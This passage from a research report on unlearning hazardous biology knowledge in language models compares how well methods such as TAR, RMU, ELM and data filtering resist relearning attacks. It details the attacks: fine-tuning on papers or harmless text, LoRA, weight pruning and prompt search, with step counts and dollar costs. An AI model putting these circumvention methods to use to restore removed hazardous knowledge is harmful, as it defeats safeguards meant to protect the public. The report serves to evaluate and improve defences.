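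The attack text and the test explain more of it. A model that trains on exam questions can learn how the exam works. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other models could answer about 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions from the options alone. A model that learned those tricks and guessed on everything else would score about 49%:

(405 + 0.25 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 0.49

To reach 60%, the model would also have to answer about 41% of the other 868 questions correctly, compared with 25% by guessing. Overlap between questions could explain some of that difference, because a random split can put one version of a question in the training set and another in the test set. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates from WMDP before using it. The rest of the difference may be real knowledge of biology, either from the training questions or from general science that the filter allowed through. The stricter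 tests remove most of the benefit of the tricks, and training on scientific papers doesn't teach them.

The threshold is also a problem because the unfiltered model reached only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so a score of 60% requires more than recovering what the filter removed. The filtered model should be compared with its unfiltered version under the same attack, but the comparison leaves out that test. Dividing the filtered model's step count by that of Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model, credits the filter with some of the difference between the two base models. Both the filtered and unfiltered versions are public, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the missing test.

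The two results are therefore compatible. The first measures how soon a model passes a test after fine-tuning on similar questions, and the second measures how much biology it learns from training on papers. The second is closer to what a developer fears. A developer who quotes the 10,000-step figure should also state the data, the learning rate and the test.

The exam effect also applies to the unlearned models, but it can't explain how quickly their scores rose. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the ELM model rose from 20.4% to above 60% after about 138 questions, while the filtered model gained less than 7 points after 3,060 questions. Different base models may account for some of that difference, but its size suggests that ELM left most of the knowledge in place.

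### A second ranking

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared methods by how much knowledge an attacker with limited resources can recover. They used eight methods to unlearn biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of each model during unlearning. They then attacked the models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which involved disturbing activations, pruning weights, or fine-tuning on biology papers or harmless text.

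The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the version of each model that best combined forgetting with general ability. PB&J removes activation directions that matter for the forget set.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
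| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Six of these methods also appear in the step-count comparison. Apart from ties, the two rankings put five of them in the same order at a learning rate of 1e-5, with TAR the most resistant, followed by RMU and RepNoise, then circuit breaking and ELM. The exception is GradDiff, which ranks first by step count but second to last here. Its high rank by step count was also the least certain, because its results varied by far the most between seeds at 5e-6 and 8e-6. Che and colleagues also report that their GradDiff model often had difficulty producing fluent text. Such a model might relearn slowly under one attack and still recover fully under the most effective of several.

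TAR's result depends heavily on how long the attack runs. It gained only 8 points under the best tampering attack, but the longest fine-tuning attack lasted 50 steps. In the step-count comparison, a TAR model passed 60% after about 66 steps at its quickest rate, so a slightly longer attack might have made TAR look much weaker. Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" anyway, because their TAR models were also barely fluent.

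The paper's main claim is that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods. The text gives limits of 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes attacks with up to 50 steps and 400 examples, so 50 steps is the safer reading. Even a single step on 64 passages from the biology retain set, which contains no hazardous material, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

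A ranking under one fine-tuning attack may not hold under another. Across 65 unlearned models, the success of different prompt attacks was closely correlated, at 0.78 to 0.97. Success varied much more among attacks that fine-tuned the models on biology text. Full fine-tuning and LoRA often succeeded on different models, so testers need to run both.

Testing both is also useful for a company that never releases its weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what unforeseen prompts might recover, though all the evidence comes from versions of one Llama model.

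### The size of earlier attacks

These differences in budget are common. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier studies of models with at least 1 billion weights. Theirs used the largest number of distinct examples, the most steps and the most examples in total, counting repeats. The next table compares it with four other attacks covered in this report.

| Study | Distinct examples | Examples seen, counting repeats |
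|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 20 to 60 | up to 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 64 to 400 | up to 800 |
| Rosati and colleagues | 1,020 | up to 3,060 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | up to 3,768 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 24,453 | about 150,000 |

An "example" may be a short question or a passage of 2,048 tokens, so attack budgets vary even more than the table shows. The smallest budgets can make a method look better than it is. Fan and colleagues found a clear benefit from SAM with at most 60 examples. But in the step-count comparison, at a learning rate of 1e-5, NPO with SAM passed 60% after about 258 questions and plain NPO after 240. SAM seems to help mostly during the first few dozen examples.

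### What the steps cost in computing

The attacker's cost matters more to a developer than the number of steps. Maiwald and colleagues put a 10,000-step run against the filtered model at about $50, or half a cent per step. Each step takes about three seconds on one H200 graphics card, based on the running times O'Brien's team reported. These steps process far more text than the six-question batches in the step-count comparison, so half a cent is a high estimate for a step there.

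At that price, bringing the ELM model past 60% at a learning rate of 1e-5 costs about 12 cents, and the GradDiff model about 35 cents. Bringing the filtered model past 60% at 3e-5 costs about 63 cents. An attacker who doesn't know the best learning rate must also pay for trial runs. Running five rates with three seeds each to the 510-step limit takes 7,650 steps, or about $38. These trial runs cost about the same whichever method the developer used, and much more than the extra steps that any method adds.

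Fine-tuning also takes less computation than a thorough search for prompts. In Che and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuning attack took 1 to 16 forward passes through the model and as many backward passes. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known automated prompt search they tested, took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes.

None of the methods in either comparison therefore raises the computing cost of relearning enough to matter to a determined attacker. That would require multiplying the number of steps by thousands, rather than by three or four.

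### What the data costs

Data can cost far more. WMDP cost at least $200,000 to make, or about $55 for each of its 3,668 questions. At that rate, writing the 756 questions that brought the filtered model past 60% would have cost about $41,000. This is a rough upper figure, because the $200,000 also paid for other material. O'Brien and colleagues similarly estimate that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

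However, attackers don't need text on the topic to recover what most unlearned models were meant to forget. Che's team restored much of the knowledge with one training step on harmless biology passages, and Łucki and colleagues had earlier done so with ten examples from a retain set. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, circuit breaking and ELM therefore add almost nothing to the data an attacker needs to recover knowledge from pretraining.

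Filtering makes the attacker find material that teaches the subject, because training the filtered model on Wikipedia text did not restore any of its biology knowledge. Such material is freely available for WMDP-Bio but may be much harder to assemble for truly dangerous knowledge. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well it works.

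Distilling into a fresh student model should also increase the amount of data needed for relearning, since Lee and colleagues' student models relearned almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data in some tests. However, neither comparison includes a distilled model. Rosati and colleagues also left out collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) and selective gradient masking (SGTM) because no trained models were publicly available.

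### What skill the attacker needs

Some defences mainly require more skill from the attacker. Undoing RMU takes little more than a suitable learning rate. Undoing TAR may also take a gentler learning-rate schedule and several seeds. At high enough settings, SpecDef makes ordinary fine-tuning break the model within about ten steps, so the attacker has to know about the defence and rebuild part of the network. When SpecDef's developers did this to a model with 360 million weights, the strongest setting they tried required about ten times as many weights, and each training step took nearly three times as long.

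Skill is the least lasting of the three obstacles, because once one person with the skill shares a relearned model, everyone else can download it without fine-tuning anything. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

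## What resistance costs in other abilities

Making a model resist relearning may make it worse at other things, which affects ordinary users whether or not anyone attacks. A method can lower the model's general ability, damage its knowledge of subjects close to the forget topic, or make it harder to fine-tune for harmless purposes. Most papers measure only general ability, usually with MMLU.

### Losses in general ability

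The table lists the main results. Scores in the last column are for WMDP-Bio unless stated otherwise. The attacks differed, so the methods can't be ranked by these scores.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Llama-3-8B | MMLU without biology subjects | 67.3% | 65.8% | 64.9%, average of 26 attacks |
| TAR for biology, Llama-3-8B | MMLU without biology subjects | 67.3% | 54.7% | 35.2%, average of the same attacks; another team's attack passed 60% |
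| TAR for chemistry, Llama-3-8B | MMLU without chemistry subjects | 68.2% | 56.5% | 27.1% on chemistry, average of 24 attacks |
| TAR for cybersecurity, Llama-3-8B | MMLU without computing subjects | 68.2% | 60.7% | 28.6% on cybersecurity, average of 24 attacks |
| NPO + SAM, Zephyr-7B | MMLU | 58% | 42% | 55% after 60 examples |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 65.1% | 64.5% | 26.4% after 100 epochs (average probability of the right answer) |
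| UNDO, Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | – | about 5 points lower | relearned more slowly |
| Deep Ignorance filter, 6.9 billion weights | tests outside biology | – | no loss found | held out for about 10,000 steps on papers, but only 126 on exam questions |

Across methods, losing more general ability doesn't bring more resistance to relearning. NPO with SAM lost more than TAR, yet failed against a much smaller attack. MLP breaking with CIR and MCU lost less than a point, but its biology test had only about 29 questions, and the method requires the developer to list the facts to remove.

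Within one method, a model trained for stronger resistance usually loses more of its other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR with two values of λ, the weight on its resistance loss. At λ = 1, the model scored 62.5% on the MMLU subjects and averaged 39.9% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks. At λ = 4, the setting they chose, those figures were 54.7% and 35.2%. Compared with the model without TAR, λ = 1 lowered the MMLU score by 4.8 points and the WMDP-Bio score after attack by about 31. Raising λ to 4 lowered MMLU by another 7.8 points but WMDP-Bio by less than 5.

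Some of TAR's drop in general ability comes from Random Mapping, the ordinary unlearning step that precedes the training for resistance. Random Mapping alone lowered the MMLU score to 59.7%, and the attacks then raised the biology score to 61.6%. Adding simulated attacks at λ = 1 improved both scores, presumably because the retain loss in that phase repaired some of the earlier damage.

### How damage can look like robustness

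To show what it knows on a multiple-choice test, a model must read the question, compare the options and produce a letter. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. If unlearning damages it so badly that it can handle only one question in ten and guesses on the others, its score is

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 25% = 29.5%

The model still has all the knowledge but scores near chance. If a short attack doesn't repair the damage, the score stays low and the model appears to have resisted relearning.

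Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found several models like this. They ran the same attack on versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with eleven methods. The attacker fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 50 documents from the forget set for five epochs (about 65 steps) at a learning rate of 1e-5. The next table shows nine of the eleven methods. ATU and the two omitted methods changed almost nothing at the settings used, so ATU's row shows roughly how the original model performs. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and LoKU trains a LoRA adapter whose starting values depend on which weights matter for the forget set.

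| Method | WMDP-Bio: before → after attack | General MMLU subjects: before → after attack | Computer security: before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8 → 70.5% | 65.7 → 66.5% | 82% |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4% | 64.7 → 64.6% | 58% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 → 68.7% | 61.4 → 64.6% | 32% |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4% | 62.9 → 64.7% | 58% |
| SimNPO | 50.2 → 69.7% | 60.8 → 65.1% | 48% |
| DPO | 64.1 → 69.8% | 64.1 → 65.7% | 70% |
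| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7% | 26.8 → 28.7% | 28% |
| GradDiff | 24.7 → 27.2% | 24.0 → 25.7% | 28% |
| LoKU | 23.4 → 24.8% | 25.3 → 25.9% | 29% |

After gradient ascent, GradDiff and LoKU, the models had collapsed and were close to guessing on every subject, although their biology scores alone suggested perfect resistance to the attack. RMU kept its general ability, but the attack raised its average score on biology and cybersecurity by 0.27 (on a scale from 0 to 1), reversing nearly all of the drop from unlearning.

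### What CoFi adds

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for signs of collapse inside the models. Their measure, Concept Fisher (CoFi), starts from how sensitive the loss on a collection of text is to each weight:

Fᵢ = mean over texts of (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

CoFi shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%

If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 4 and 3 before unlearning and 4 and 2 after it, the shift would be 1/5, or 20%. The real calculation covers the weight matrices in every layer and uses logarithms to keep the numbers stable.

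They compute the shift separately for forget text, harmless text on neighbouring subjects, and Wikipedia. RMU produced shifts of 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so the change was mostly confined to the forget topic and neighbouring subjects. Gradient ascent produced shifts of 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%. They call a model "globally destructive" if its shift on Wikipedia is nearly as large as the other two, or larger.

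Across the eleven attacked models, the rank correlation between the CoFi shift on forget text and the score recovered was 0.65 (p = 0.030). Among the eight that had not collapsed, the ordinary correlation was 0.76 (p = 0.028) and the rank correlation 0.68 (p = 0.062). Both samples are very small and come from one base model and one attack.

The correlations are also weak evidence about resistance. Three of the eight models had forgotten almost nothing, so they had almost nothing to recover. In each of the other five, the attack brought back between 95% and 111% of the lost score, so the amount recovered mainly reflects how much the method had suppressed. Among those five, the correlation between CoFi shift and recovery is about −0.4, based on the published figures.

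CoFi isn't needed to detect collapse either, since an MMLU score of 24% to 27% already shows it, and a full TRIAGE evaluation takes two to three hours for a model of this size. CoFi may be more useful for finding changes that accuracy scores miss, but Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that it predicts damage. Across twelve methods, they measured how much more the forget topic changed than neighbouring subjects, first by CoFi and then by accuracy, and found a correlation of −0.13 between the two measures.

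### Why damage is not removal

Low recovery in a collapsed model doesn't necessarily mean that the damage destroyed the knowledge. In another of Ataee and Triantafillou's results, gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B at 26.3% on the general subjects and at chance on both forget topics. The same short attack then raised its average forget score by 0.17, about 55% of what it had lost.

Deeb and Roger tested the question more directly by varying the strength of RMU on their Years questions. They lowered the weight on RMU's retain loss from 1,000 to zero. As the weight fell, the model first lost accuracy on the dates it was meant to forget while keeping most of its other knowledge. With the strongest unlearning, its accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

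They then ran their usual attack on each model, and accuracy on the held-out dates was still high afterwards, even for the model at 25%. That model must have regained its ability to answer questions to score well, so the attack reversed both the general damage and the forgetting. The attack also often succeeded against other methods when they were run without a retain loss. Deeb and Roger conclude that the need to preserve other abilities does not explain why these methods fail to remove information.

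This seems to conflict with the results from the collapsed Llama models, but the attacks were very different in size. Deeb and Roger's attacker had 628 questions and tuned the learning rate. Ataee and Triantafillou used 50 documents at one learning rate, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. The unlearning methods also differed, and gradient ascent may do damage that is harder to repair than RMU's. Nobody has run the larger attack on the collapsed Llama models, so we don't know whether they still contain the knowledge.

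### Knowledge close to the forget topic

In these tests, Llama-3.1-8B's loss in computer security after RMU closely resembled Zephyr-7B's loss in virology, which didn't show in its MMLU average. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the general subjects by one point, but its computer security score was 24 points below that of the nearly unchanged ATU model. Only 100 of MMLU's more than 15,000 questions are about computer security, so a drop of that size lowers the overall average by less than 0.2 points.

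The damage was uneven. RMU scored 74% in college biology and 49% in virology, compared with 77% and 53% for ATU. These tests had 144 and 166 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Adaptive-RMU had lower forget scores, but it also scored 31% in virology and 32% in computer security, which is close to guessing in two subjects that the developer wanted the model to keep.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's ability to read or write about a subject. After DPO, accuracy in neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6% of its original value, but perplexity on text about those subjects rose to about 10²⁸ times its original value, which means the model assigned far lower probabilities to ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text did not change.

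An attacker can reverse this loss. On small samples of neighbouring questions, the attack raised the RMU model's scores from 60.0% to 77.5% in biology and from 50.0% to 75.0% in computer security, the same scores as the original model. Honest users of the published model therefore have a worse assistant for computer security, while someone who attacks it for about 65 steps recovers both the neighbouring and the hazardous knowledge.

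TAR's published MMLU scores leave out the subjects related to each forget topic, so they don't measure how much TAR harms performance on those subjects. The retrained version's oversensitivity to harmless biology questions suggests that it does some harm.

The main drawback of data filtering, too, is the loss of other abilities. The Deep Ignorance models scored at chance on one of the stricter biology tests, and the blocklist also removed harmless biology documents. More precise filters reduce this loss.

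### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

People download open models partly to adapt them, so a defence that blocks all fine-tuning removes much of their value. TAR still allows fine-tuning on at least one subject, economics. The version for biology learned it, as an earlier section described, and so did the version for chemistry, whose score on economics questions rose from 58.6% to 62.8% while its score on hazardous chemistry went from 28.4% to 27.5%.

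The economics training used a learning rate of 2e-6, a tenth of the lowest rate in TAR's simulated attacks, so it didn't test how well the model learns when customers train at ordinary rates. Tamirisa and colleagues also don't report how much the undefended model gained from the same training, so it's unclear whether a gain of 4 or 5 points is normal or whether TAR slowed the learning.

TAR's loss function helps explain why training on the forget topic can break the whole model. The retain loss measures general ability only before the simulated attack, so training doesn't reward the model for staying capable afterwards. In preliminary tests, many of the models trained with the other methods kept their general knowledge after an attack.

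Tamirisa and colleagues consider TAR's breakdown acceptable because keeping the model working is the attacker's responsibility. That is reasonable for a deliberate attacker, but not for a customer whose data happens to include biology. The breakdown also makes the result harder to interpret, because a low biology score in a broken model doesn't show that the knowledge was inaccessible.

Update-matched unlearning (UMU) was designed to avoid this problem, and the model treated with it learned news classification slightly better than the one treated with GradDiff alone. SpecDef slows fine-tuning on every topic, so the settings that block an attacker's fine-tuning can also block a customer's.

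### Whether the cost is inherent

The filtered model is the best evidence that a model can resist relearning without losing general ability. It performs normally outside biology and resists relearning better than any edited model under the same long attack. The losses in the table must therefore come from how the other methods produce resistance, not from resistance itself. However, this evidence comes from fairly weak models, and a stronger one might have more abilities that depend on the removed text.

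Bruce Lee argues that the same weights support many abilities, which would make a finished model harder to edit. With more compute, a developer can use distillation to repair some of the damage to other abilities, but Lee and colleagues used too little compute to repair Gemma-2-2B fully.

Distillation also passes on the teacher's losses in other abilities, such as the 8 points that the best arithmetic teacher lost on addition and subtraction. The quality of the first unlearning step therefore sets a limit that more compute alone can't remove.

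Some of the other losses are inherent. If harmless and dangerous virology depend on the same facts, no method can remove those facts for one purpose and keep them for the other. A resistant model is also harder for everyone to retrain on the forget topic, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to do so. A developer can reduce these losses by defining the forget topic more narrowly or by giving trusted users a separate model, but not by strengthening the defence.

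### Checking a claim of cheap resistance

Resistance is easier to judge when a paper reports scores from before and after the attack on the forget topic, general ability, neighbouring subjects, and a harmless task that the model has been fine-tuned to learn. A low forget score is good evidence only if general ability is still high after the attack. If both are low, the attacked model is broken, and the attack needs to be retried at a lower learning rate before the defence gets credit. If the forget score was already high before the attack, a small rise means only that there was little left to recover.

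Slow relearning needs a further control for general damage. The tester can fine-tune the original and the unlearned model on an unrelated new task and compare their speeds. Suppose that the original model needs 20 steps to reach the threshold on the forget topic and 40 steps to learn the new task, while the unlearned model needs 60 and 80:

slowdown on the forget topic = 60 / 20 = 3

slowdown on the unrelated task = 80 / 40 = 2

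If the damage slows both kinds of learning equally, it accounts for a factor of two, and only a factor of 1.5 (3/2) is specific to the forget topic. A paper that reported only the first ratio, 3, would overstate the topic-specific resistance by a factor of two.

Another control is to compare models with the same general ability, as both Shilov et al. and Chen et al. did. If a method loses 10 points on MMLU, the fair comparison is with a simpler method applied strongly enough to lose 10 points too, with both models subjected to the same attack.
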